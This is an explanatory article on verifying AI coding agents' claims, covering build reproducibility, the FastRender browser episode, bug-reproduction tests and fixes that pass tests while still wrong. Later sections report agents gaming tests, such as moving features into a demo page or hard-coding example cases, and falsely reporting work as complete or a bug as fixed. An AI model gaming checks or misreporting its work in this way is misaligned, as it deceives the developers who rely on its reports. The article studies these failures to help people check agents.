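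On the first attempt, Claude Code's projects ran 96% of the time in JavaScript but 18% in Java, while Gemini's ran 84% of the time in JavaScript but 32% in Python. After repairs, every combination of agent and language reached at least 94%, and most repairs took no more than three rounds. A developer who hears only that an agent got the program running can't tell whether it ran from the original instructions or after several rounds of error messages.

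The new figures also contradict some of the old ones. In 2025 Claude Code scored 80% in Java and Gemini 100% in Python. The tasks, prompts, containers and agent versions all changed between the studies, so the drop doesn't show that agents got worse, but it does mean that a team can't predict its own failure rate from either study. In both studies, agents also had to create small projects from nothing. An agent that changes one line in the theatre's existing website starts with a manifest that already works, and it may add no libraries.

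Vangala and Malik give more reliable figures for the gap between declared and installed packages. For each package the agent declared, the package manager installed an average of 11.4 in JavaScript, 4.0 in Java and 2.1 in Python. In JavaScript, about 62% of the packages the programs loaded were absent from the agent's first manifest, and about 49% of those in the manifest were never loaded. A checker who wants to know what was on the machine should therefore save the package manager's list of installed packages after the build.

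C++ projects failed for a different reason. Claude Code's code failed at the first attempt in 32 of the 50 C++ tasks, and in 28 of those the agent had assumed that a system library, such as OpenSSL for encryption, was already installed. Many developers' machines have the library, so the same project could have built for the developer and failed for a colleague with a clean container. The agent fixed all 28 once it saw the error.

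The researchers also ran Claude Code on each task three times, from scratch. It never declared the same set of libraries in all three runs, for any task in any language. To reproduce an agent's result, the colleague therefore has to rebuild the files the agent delivered rather than ask it to write the program again.

A failed rebuild is weak evidence against an agent, because established software often fails to build too. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attempt to build 729 actively maintained Python packages and run their tests. After several rounds of repair, 84.2% of the packages built, 65.3% got as far as running tests, and 42.0% met the final standard of at least one passing test and no failures. These figures suggest that a broken build often has an ordinary cause, but they don't show that agents do better than people, because the final standard requires more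 than software that runs.

### FastRender: a claim with no revision and no instructions

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, publicised a project that outsiders at first could not build. Its engineer Wilson Lin described the project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post published on 14 January. Hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week to build a web browser from scratch, writing more than a million lines of code. Some agents planned, others carried out the tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The post included a video and a link to the code of the browser, called FastRender, but did not specify a revision or include build instructions.

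Lin wrote that new agents could "make meaningful progress" on the code and that building a browser is extremely difficult, but he did not state outright that the browser worked. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went a little further, writing on X that it "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that Truell's post drew more than 6 million views. She also quoted a Cursor engineer who said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

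Two days after Lin's post, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that an attempt to build the browser had failed with 34 compiler errors. The blogger then went back through the last 100 commits and could not find one that compiled cleanly. Several recent CI runs had failed, and Cursor had merged recent pull requests despite failing checks. The blogger proposed that any newly announced browser should at least compile with a supported set of tools and display a trivial web page.

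By 19 January the repository had build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them on a Mac and described the result in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. He downloaded the code, fetched one component from a separate repository, and ran a build command that enabled the browser's window. The window opened, and Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once.

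The failed attempt showed that an outsider could not confirm Cursor's result from what the company had published. Other people had also reported dozens of compiler errors, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one machine. But embedding-shapes went too far in suggesting that the browser had never been able to build. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by 23 January, and Lin estimated that the agents were making thousands an hour at their peak. At that rate, 100 commits cover six minutes or less. The last 100 may have come more slowly, but they were a small part of the history, and the images in Cursor's post could have come from an earlier revision that did compile.

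The successful attempt showed that one later revision built on a Mac and displayed two real pages, but it couldn't confirm the state of Cursor's code on 14 January. Willison's note suggests that the company had fixed both the failing CI and the missing instructions within the previous day, so the code may have improved along with the README. His commands download the newest revision, so anyone who runs them now will be testing different code, and he didn't record which revision he got.

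A working window also couldn't show whether the agents had built the browser "from scratch". Willison took the odd display faults as a sign that they had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. A few days later he interviewed Lin for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), and they went through the project's list of libraries. The agents had chosen existing libraries for drawing graphics and shaping text, and had copied in and modified another that works out parts of a page's layout. Lin said he had never told them how much to write themselves. The agents had also switched JavaScript off in the settings while they were still working on that part, so the pages in the demonstration loaded without it, which a screenshot would not have shown.

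In the same interview, Lin explained why he had let the agents commit code with errors. If every commit had to compile, agents would have to wait for one another, and with about 2,000 running at once, that could have become a bottleneck. He said the errors were small, such as a syntax mistake, and that agents usually fixed them within a few commits. The errors appeared at a stable rate and did not accumulate.

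This is a reasonable way to study how large groups of agents work together, and Lin said that Cursor never meant the browser for real use. It also fits what embedding-shapes found. If some agents keep introducing errors while others fix old ones, the number of errors can stay steady while every commit contains some. An outsider who downloads the newest revision will often get a broken one, so the developers need to say which revision works. Cursor could have kept its loose rule for everyday commits and still published the identifier of one commit that compiled, with the command that built it.

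## Reproducing the bug, then the fix

An agent that reports a bug fix makes two claims: the old code had the bug, and the change removes it. Running only the new code tests neither properly, because a program that works now may also have worked before. If the theatre's colleague sees a €20 refund on revision 9be07d3, the fix may work, or 4f2a9c1 might have refunded €20 on the colleague's machine too. The colleague therefore needs both revisions, built in the same clean environment, and six steps:

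| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Make the reported symptom appear on the old revision | The bug never existed, or the checker's machine lacks a condition that triggers it |
| 2. Compare the failure with the bug report | A different fault, or a broken test, caused the failure |
| 3. Apply only the fix | Another edit, such as a library upgrade, removed the symptom |
| 4. Run the same steps again | The fix has no effect on the symptom |
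| 5. Run the older tests | The fix broke something that those tests cover |
| 6. Remove the fix and run the steps once more | Something else changed between the runs, such as an outside service that recovered |

A bug report needs to be reproduced even when it is detailed enough to look like evidence. *Reproduce the Claim*, a lesson on building teams of agents from the web-hosting company Vercel, treats even a specific report such as "Empty messages are delivered" as an untested claim. In the lesson, an investigating agent runs the smallest temporary test that could show whether the report is true. The agent must give a command and its output as evidence and leave the product's files unchanged. Developers then try the agent on one real bug and one report with a false premise, to see whether it reaches different conclusions.

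### A Django bug, from issue text to verdict

Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, can store a short message, such as "Booking saved", and show it on the next page a visitor opens. A message can carry extra tags, a piece of text that the page can use when displaying the message. A user reported that if this text was empty, Django returned it from storage as None, Python's value for "nothing here". The user's page then tried to search the tags for a word, which caused an error because Python can't search None.

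Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, use this report to illustrate their system, which writes tests from bug reports. A checker would work through the bug like this:

1. **Old revision, the user's steps.** The checker opens a Python prompt, creates a message with empty tags, encodes it for storage and decodes it again. The original tags are an empty text and the decoded ones are None, as the user reported.
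2. **Old revision, ReProAgent's test.** The test repeats those steps and makes three comparisons. The first confirms that the original tags are an empty text, and it passes. The second expects the same of the decoded tags, and it fails because they are None. This matches the report. A failure at the first comparison would have meant that the test had built the message wrongly.
3. **The fix.** Django's encoder kept the tags only if Python counted them as true, and Python counts an empty text as false. The checker changes that one condition so that the encoder leaves the tags out only when they are None.
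4. **With the fix, the same test.** All three comparisons hold and the test passes.
5. **With the fix, the older tests.** The checker runs Django's existing tests on both revisions and compares the lists of failures. The fix passes this step if no test fails that passed before.
6. **Without the fix again.** The old condition is back, and the test fails at the second comparison, as in run 2.

The verdict on the bug is "reproduced" after runs 1 and 2. The verdict on the fix is also "reproduced" if the older tests show no new failures. Zhang and colleagues' measure uses only runs 2 and 4, so it doesn't detect damage elsewhere in Django.

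The fifth run needs some care because tests can affect one another. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) examined Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, and excluded 180 of them as unworkable, most often because tests gave different results when run one at a time than when run together. A checker should therefore run the whole set of tests the same way on both revisions.

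### Fail-to-pass tests, and why an import error is not a failure

ReProAgent's Django test is a fail-to-pass test. An older test that passes on both revisions is a pass-to-pass test and guards against side effects. *StatePortal* (2026) points out that these labels depend on the two revisions, and that only running the test on both can establish them. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) found that some tests developers had written for a fix also passed on the old code, so those tests could not have detected the bug.

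The opposite mistake is to count any failure on the old code as a reproduction of the bug. A command that runs a test reports success or failure through an exit code. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, note that a failure code can come from the test, the environment or another command in the same action. An import error, for example, means that the machine couldn't find a library or piece of code the program needed. It usually stops a test file in its opening lines, before the theatre's test has bought or returned a ticket, so the run is inconclusive.

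Counting a crash caused by the test environment as a reproduction of the bug can create false evidence for a fix. Suppose the refund test crashes on 4f2a9c1, the commit before the fix, because a library is missing. The colleague installs the library, moves on to 9be07d3, which contains the fix, and sees the test pass. The record now shows a failure before the fix and a pass after it, but the result changed because the library was installed. Rerunning the test on 4f2a9c1 with the library in place would expose the error.

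The same thing can happen even if the checker makes no mistake. If the agent's fix adds a new function and its test imports that function, the test will crash on the old code, which lacks it. The test may pass on the new code whether or not refunds work. Testing something that both revisions have, such as the refund page, is safer. An import error counts as the symptom only if the bug report describes one, for example because the program no longer starts on a new version of Python.

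Broken set-ups are common in tests that agents write. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, studied 994 tests that two systems had written with small OpenAI models. Of these, 435 failed to reproduce their bug. Problems with the environment caused 120 of the failures, and incorrect use of a library caused another 101. Only 19 came from misunderstanding what the bug report required.

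One of the two systems, AssertFlip, largely avoided environment errors. It first writes a test that passes on the faulty code, which shows that the test can run, and then reverses what the test expects. When both systems used the same model, 5 of AssertFlip's 263 tests had environment errors, compared with 34 of 464 for the other system, OpenHands. A checker can likewise first confirm that the test runs to the end when it expects the faulty €60.

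ReProAgent deals with the problem by reviewing every failure. A language model compares the bug report, the test and the output, and asks three things:

- Does the test exercise the function and conditions in the report?
- Does the failure come from the test's own logic, and not from a syntax error or a missing library?
- Does the error match the one in the report?

A human checker can ask the same questions in the second step.

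### Four verdicts

A checker should give each claim one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example from the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The claimed result occurs under the claimed conditions | The refund is €60 on 4f2a9c1, €20 with the fix and €60 again without it |
| Not reproduced | The run reaches the behaviour under the claimed conditions, and the claimed result does not occur | The refund is still €60 with the fix |
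| Inconclusive | The run breaks down before it reaches the behaviour | The test account can't log in, so there is no refund to look at |
| Reproduced only under altered conditions | The result occurs, but only after the checker changes something that the claim does not mention | The refund is €60 only with an older payment library than the one in the lock file |

The colleague can confirm the fix only if they have reproduced the bug. If they never get a €60 refund on the old revision, no number of correct refunds on the new one can show that the fix did anything, and the verdict on the fix remains inconclusive.

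A verdict of "not reproduced" requires evidence that the run reached the behaviour in question. *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026) studied an agent that reproduces bugs by operating web pages. Between 60% and 74% of its failures came from difficulty operating the pages' changing controls, and some of the others came from missing preconditions. An agent that can't press the refund button produces no evidence about refunds, so "could not reproduce the bug" often means that the result is inconclusive.

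It can be hard to tell whether a checker is matching the user's conditions or altering them. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) describes a report about Day.js, a JavaScript library for dates. The report gives a date and the correct description of how long ago it was, but the library's answer also depends on the current time and on an optional plugin. A checker who sets the clock to the time of the report and enables the plugin is restoring the user's conditions, so the verdict should still be "reproduced". Adding an artificial delay to the code, however, creates conditions that the user didn't have. The result may show that a fault exists, but not that any user would run into it, and the verdict should list the changes.

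Rajski (2026) gives an example of a useful record in *Closing the Agent Loop*. He asked Claude Code to reproduce a fault in Expensify, an app for expense claims, in which dragging one stop of a journey selected all three stops at once. Before interacting with the app, the agent had to list every condition in the bug report, including those outside the numbered steps. Its final report had to give a clear yes or no, evidence for each condition, and any deviations or assumptions.

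Rajski then relied on that report without replaying the session, so his evidence came from the agent rather than from an independent reproduction. The agent also proposed a cause, based on a warning that two rows in the list had the same identifier. That explanation fits the symptom, but nobody had tested it by giving the rows different identifiers and dragging again.

### Bugs that appear only sometimes

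Some bugs show up in only some runs, often because they depend on timing or on what else the machine is doing. For these bugs, one clean run with the fix in place is weak evidence that the fix works, because most runs of the old code were clean too.

If a bug shows in a share *p* of runs, each run has a chance of 1 − *p* of being clean while the bug is still there. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean by luck is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a bug seen in one run of five, *p* is 0.2. Thirteen clean runs would happen by luck 5.5% of the time, and 14 would happen 4.4% of the time. A checker who wants that chance to be below 5% therefore needs 14 clean runs. Rarer bugs need many more:

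| Share of runs that show the bug | Clean runs for a chance below 5% | Clean runs for a chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |

The 5% is the chance of seeing that many clean runs if the fix did nothing, not the chance that the fix is wrong. A fix that only made the bug rarer could easily pass, since a bug that appears in 2% of runs would still give 14 clean runs 75% of the time. But a single run that shows the same symptom with the fix in place refutes a claim that the bug is gone.

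The value of *p* is also an estimate, and five runs are too few to base it on. A bug that appears in 5% of runs has a 23% chance of showing up at least once in five. A colleague who then took its rate to be 20% would have a 49% chance of seeing 14 clean runs even if nothing had been fixed. Ten failures in 50 runs of the old revision would support an estimate of 20% much better. Even then the true rate could be as low as about 10%, so a cautious colleague would plan for 29 clean runs.

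The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of failing. Load can change that chance. If the refund bug appears only when two customers pay at the same moment, its rate on a quiet test machine may be close to zero, and a hundred clean runs there would be weak evidence that the bug won't appear on a busy Friday evening.

Timing can also keep repeated runs from being independent. If the bug appears only while a nightly backup is running, 14 runs in one afternoon amount to little more than a single observation. Stored data can cause the same problem. The first run may save the correct ticket price in a cache, a temporary store that later runs read from, so those runs never reach the faulty line. A failed run can also leave a damaged record that makes every later run fail.

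A checker can reduce these problems by restoring the same data before each run and alternating between the two revisions under the same load. If the old revision keeps failing about one run in five while the new one keeps passing, the conditions could still produce the bug. Alternating also covers the sixth step by repeating the run without the fix, which would often pass if tried only once.

### How often agents can write the test themselves

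Researchers measure how well agents reproduce bugs by testing them on bugs that developers have already fixed. They give an agent the bug report and the old code but not the fix. The agent succeeds if it writes a test that fails on the old code and passes once the developers' fix is applied. *SWT-Bench* (2024) applied this measure to Python bugs from GitHub, and the best agent in its early results succeeded on 18.5% of a subset of them. ReProAgent reached 58.4% on the same subset in 2026.

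Early results from Google show why it is not enough for a test to fail on the old code. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave their agent 20 attempts at each of 80 internal bugs. The agent wrote at least one failing test for 85% of the bugs, but it wrote one that passed after the developers' fix for only 28%.

Kusama and colleagues published more recent figures in September 2026. Their benchmark has 1,963 bug reports and feature requests in eight programming languages, and they tested agents on 340 of them. Their definition of success is stricter, because none of the agent's tests may fail once the developers' fix is in place.

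| Agent and model | A test fails on the old code | A test also passes with the developers' fix | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 79% | 65% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 69% | 56% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 60% | 51% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna | 82% | 53% | 44% |

Results also varied by programming language. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks but 52.5% of the C++ tasks, with about 40 tasks in each language. A team that works in C++ should not rely on Python scores.

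The gap between the first two columns matters to anyone checking a new bug, because there is no developers' fix to compare with. In 11% of the tasks where Claude Opus 5 wrote a failing test, none of its failing tests passed with the developers' fix. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 18%. A failing test from an agent therefore still needs the comparison in step two.

Kusama and colleagues describe several ways in which these tests go wrong:

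- For the search tool ripgrep, an agent's test expected line numbers in the output but did not turn on the option that displays them.
- For Jackson Databind, a Java library, a test reused an existing helper that demanded a particular error message, which the bug report did not require.
- For Express, a framework for web servers, the agent first wrote a test that reproduced the bug. It then edited the test to meet the project's style rules, and the new version no longer exercised the reported behaviour.

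In the first two cases, the test would have rejected a correct fix. The Express case shows why a checker should run the final version of a test on the old code, even if an earlier version failed there for the right reason.

A test can also meet the fail-to-pass standard without capturing the reported bug. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example from Django. A tool that had never seen the bug report generated a test that changed from fail to pass but had nothing to do with the reported fault in loading part of a list. Such mismatches seem to be rare when the author of the test has read the report. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) reports that a manual check found 74 of 75 automatically generated fail-to-pass reproductions to be valid.

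### Whether a reproducing test helps to choose a fix

A coding agent often writes both the fix and the test, then reports that the test failed before and passes now. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable that result is. They ran a Google agent 20 times on each of 120 internal bugs and checked every fix against the developers' own test for that bug, which the agent could not see.

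The agent produced a fix that passed the hidden test in only 18% of its attempts. The share was 44% among attempts in which the agent's own test failed on the old code and passed with its fix. Running the agent's test this way was therefore useful for choosing between fixes, but most of the fixes that met this condition were still wrong. The share rose to 77% when the agent's test also passed with the developers' fix, but a checker can't know in advance whether it will. These figures come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, on difficult internal bugs, so they don't predict how current agents would perform.

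Adding a language model to judge whether the test had failed for the right reason raised the 44% only to 45%, and asking the agent to write its test before the fix raised it only to 48%.

A good test can also help an agent write the fix. In the 2025 Google study, Cheng and colleagues ran their repair system on 23 bugs for which they already had a working, generated fail-to-pass test. The system found a fix that passed the developers' test for 17 of the bugs when it was given the generated test, and for 13 without it. The researchers describe this result as an upper limit because they had used the real fix to select the generated tests.

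The benefit is smaller when the tests are less selective. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gave a repair agent 1,104 fail-to-pass tests, one at a time, and the share of correct fixes rose from 68.4% to 72.6%. All of that gain came from the half of the tests that were better at rejecting wrong fixes. Another 474 tests failed even with the correct fix, and these lowered the share from 44.5% to 40.9%, probably because the agent tried to satisfy a false requirement.

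Telling agents to write more tests does not seem to help. Chen and colleagues ran four models on 500 tasks each, with instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The number of tasks each model solved changed by 0 to 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Many of the files the agents wrote were for inspecting the program and had more lines that printed values than lines that checked them, so they are a poor substitute for a test that fails on the reported bug.

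*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* also shows the risk of letting one agent write both the test and the fix. Both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated. A likely reason is that the same misreading affected both, as with Codex CLI and the rules file in Dhuri's study. At the theatre, a colleague is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake if they write the refund test from the customer's complaint before looking at the agent's code.

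## When the tests pass and the fix is still wrong

A passing test supports a fix only if a wrong fix would fail it. In the theatre's refund test, all three tickets cost €20. Suppose the agent had written code that calculates each refund by dividing the order's total by the number of tickets. The test would still fail on the old revision and pass on the new one, and anyone could reproduce those results. But a customer who bought an adult ticket for €20 and a child's ticket for €10, and then returned the child's ticket, would get €15 instead of €10.

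Sometimes the agent's own tests have already failed. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on 300 requests that coding agents got wrong. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in the final grading also appeared in the agent's output, and it was still failing the last time it appeared there. Reading the full output is enough to catch those cases, but it doesn't help when every test really passes.

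### A flush in the wrong place

Programs often hold output in a buffer, a temporary store, and send it on in batches. Flushing the buffer sends the waiting text immediately. For example, a command-line tool might write "Working...", flush, spend a minute on a task and then write "OK". Django's command-line tools write through a wrapper around the real output, and according to a bug report, flushing this wrapper had no effect. The fix was to make the wrapper pass the flush on to the real output.

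In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave this bug to agents running on two small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2. Both Devstral runs added a flush method that passes the call to the real output if that output supports it. Both Qwen runs produced the same patch, which put the flush inside the wrapper's write method. Every write now flushed the output, but the wrapper's own flush still did nothing.

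Django's official test uses a mock that records whether anything has flushed the real output. The test writes "Working...", flushes the wrapper, writes "OK" and then checks the record. With Qwen's patch, each write triggered a flush of the real output, so the mock recorded a flush even though the explicit call to flush the wrapper did nothing. The test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, just as it does with the correct fix.

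Gao exposed the mistake by clearing the record after the first write, flushing the wrapper and looking for a new entry. With Qwen's patch, there was none. Gao also tried an output object that can write but has no flush method. The original code accepted such objects, but Qwen's patch causes an error because it tries to flush them at every write.

| Code | Official test | Calls that came from the wrapper's flush | Flush after clearing the record | Output with no flush method |
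|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fails | 0 | Fails | Works |
| Official fix | Passes | 1 | Passes | Works |
| Qwen's patch (both runs) | Passes | 0 | Fails | Causes an error |
| Devstral's patches (both runs) | Passes | 1 | Passes | Works |

Qwen's patch would probably also pass the six-step procedure for checking a fix. Removing the patch brings the original failure back, and the patch passed every other official check that Gao ran. A person who ran the tool might be satisfied too, because "Working..." would appear as soon as the tool wrote it. The fault matters when a program writes text directly to the real output and then flushes the wrapper. The text isn't flushed, because no write has gone through the wrapper.

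Another weakness of the official test is that it can pass without an explicit flush. When Gao deleted the flush step from the test, the official fix still passed, probably because Python automatically closes and flushes the wrapper when the program has finished with it.

These results don't show how common such mistakes are. The two Qwen runs produced identical patches, so they amount to one case. Gao's main experiments covered 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, which Gao chose because they suited the question. Larger models may make this mistake less often, but the official test would still accept it.

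### When the agent's edit breaks the test runner

An edit can also stop the tests from starting. Pytest is a program for running Python tests, and its developers also use it to test pytest. Gao gave an agent a bug involving the mode of one of pytest's internal file objects, the label that shows how a file is open. The agent also edited a neighbouring function, deleting the line that returned its result. Pytest calls that function when it starts, so it crashed before running any of the four checks, and all four were inconclusive.

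Gao then put back only the deleted line. Pytest started normally, the three checks on existing behaviour passed, and the check for the reported bug failed. The crash had hidden that the fix didn't work. This agent had not claimed success, but another did after a similar crash in Django. It had used a name without importing it, in a function that Django's test runner also needs. Both test suites crashed before reaching the relevant tests, and the agent still reported the bug as fixed.

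Checking how many tests ran is a quick safeguard, since a crash at startup leaves the count at zero. The choice of tests also matters. In another pytest case, agents using each of the two models made the same faulty change to how pytest finds recorded warnings. The change passed the two checks the agents had been given, and they reported success, but it failed the wider tests already in the project. Running all of a project's tests takes more computer time than running the few closest to the bug, but it requires no new work from the checker.

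### How often accepted fixes are wrong

SWE-bench, a benchmark, gives agents real bugs from open-source Python projects and checks their patches by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that human reviewers screened for quality. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three tools' patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. When they ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

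The researchers then looked for faults that none of the existing tests could reveal. Their program, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. In these tests, 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all the accepted patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by just over six percentage points.

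One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Creating a point with evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. A tool's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. When PatchDiff created a point with an imaginary coordinate, the developers' fix rejected it but the tool's patch accepted it.

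A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong, because a bug report often allows more than one solution. The tools are also old, so the 11% is not a good estimate for current agents. But the study shows that running all the existing tests catches some wrong fixes and misses others.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, they checked for features the description never mentioned.

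For example, one task asked for a change to Pylint, a tool that looks for faults in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. An agent that solved the problem but gave the function a different name would have failed with an import error. OpenAI chose tasks that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

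OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the answer can pass even a faulty test. On one Django task, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the release notes.

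OpenAI later found similar faults in another benchmark. It pointed out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. The same is true of the old tests a team uses to check an agent. If a test fails, the checker has to find out whether the agent broke a promised behaviour or only did something differently.

### Whether the project would accept the change

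A change that does what the user asked may still be unfit to merge. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the changes by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

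All four passing changes lacked adequate tests, three lacked documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. That estimate is rough and comes from a very small sample, and both projects have unusually high standards. The model is also far behind current ones.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study that better tested what projects accept. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR found that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after it allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style.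 The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

Newer benchmarks try to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours per task defining what they would require before merging a change. In version 1.1, a change that fails any essential requirement scores zero (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison.

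The main score in version 1.1 includes partial credit. If version 2.0 works the same way, 49.1% is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The tasks are also difficult by design, so the score can't be compared with METR's figure of one half.

Missing documentation would not disprove a report that the theatre's refunds work, but it would be evidence against a claim that the change was ready to merge.

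### What agents do when they can see the tests

Giving an agent the tests can change what it builds. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot CLI to rebuild a table for web pages, moving it from one web framework, React, to another, Angular. The new table had to behave like the original and be a library that other developers could reuse. The researchers had 222 tests that operated a demonstration page in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's.

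The researchers ran the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12 it could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. They then checked whether four features (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) worked through the library.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with at least one feature missing from the library or unused |
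|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Available, and the agent ran them | 11 | 221 or 222 | 7 |
| Available, but the agent did not run them | 1 | 161 | 0 |

In those seven runs, the agent had written the missing features into the demonstration page. The tests passed because they used that page, but a developer who installed the library would not have got the features. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library. Its report described a finished component and listed 222 passing tests, although the researchers counted 221.

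Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the library with code that did nothing, to confirm which code made the tests pass. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the result did not depend on the library. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run where the page did use the library.

The instructions called for reusable parts in every run. In half of the runs with tests, they also included a warning to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. Claude kept its library intact in all three of its runs with that warning, but GPT-5.5 moved features into the page in both of the runs where it had the warning and ran the tests. The study covered a single task, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. When the tests were hidden, the agents built real libraries, but these lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours.

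In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of gap across 25 tasks in which coding agents had to build, extend or improve other AI agents. For the ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent received written requirements and two example cases. The researchers then tested the agent it built on six unseen cases, each based on something in the requirements.

In 11 of 50 runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples at the end of development. Those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of them, the coding agent had written the two example cases directly into the code. When the researchers later repeated the ten tasks with a longer time limit and a few other changes, the average was 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases.

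The example cases were still useful. On two tasks, the researchers varied the number of examples and ran each version three times. Providing two examples instead of none raised the average score on unseen cases by 34 points on one task and 29 on the other, but adding two more brought no improvement. Reading the code was much less informative. When the researchers excluded the weakest coding agent, a language model that reviewed the source code gave almost the same average mark to products that scored zero on the unseen cases as to the rest.

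The researchers also compared the coding agents' final reports with their records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building an agent and 3 of 19 on improving one. All nine reports claimed that the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine of 61 is small compared with the number of products that failed, probably because an agent's records cover only the cases it tried. If it passed both examples and reported success, its records would not show that the product fails on other cases.

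### Security patches that block only the known attack

Weak tests are especially dangerous when the bug is a security flaw, because an attacker can look for inputs the tests leave out. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair such flaws. They chose six recent flaws, in software including the Linux kernel and Google Chrome, whose official fixes had each involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

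The models produced 6,480 patches between them. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results after the researchers removed 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official fix:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
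| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes was 31% when the researchers gave the model only correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, and 15% when they gave it wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix. The 26% figure covers all the prompts, including the misleading ones, so 31% is the fairer figure for a developer with a reliable report.

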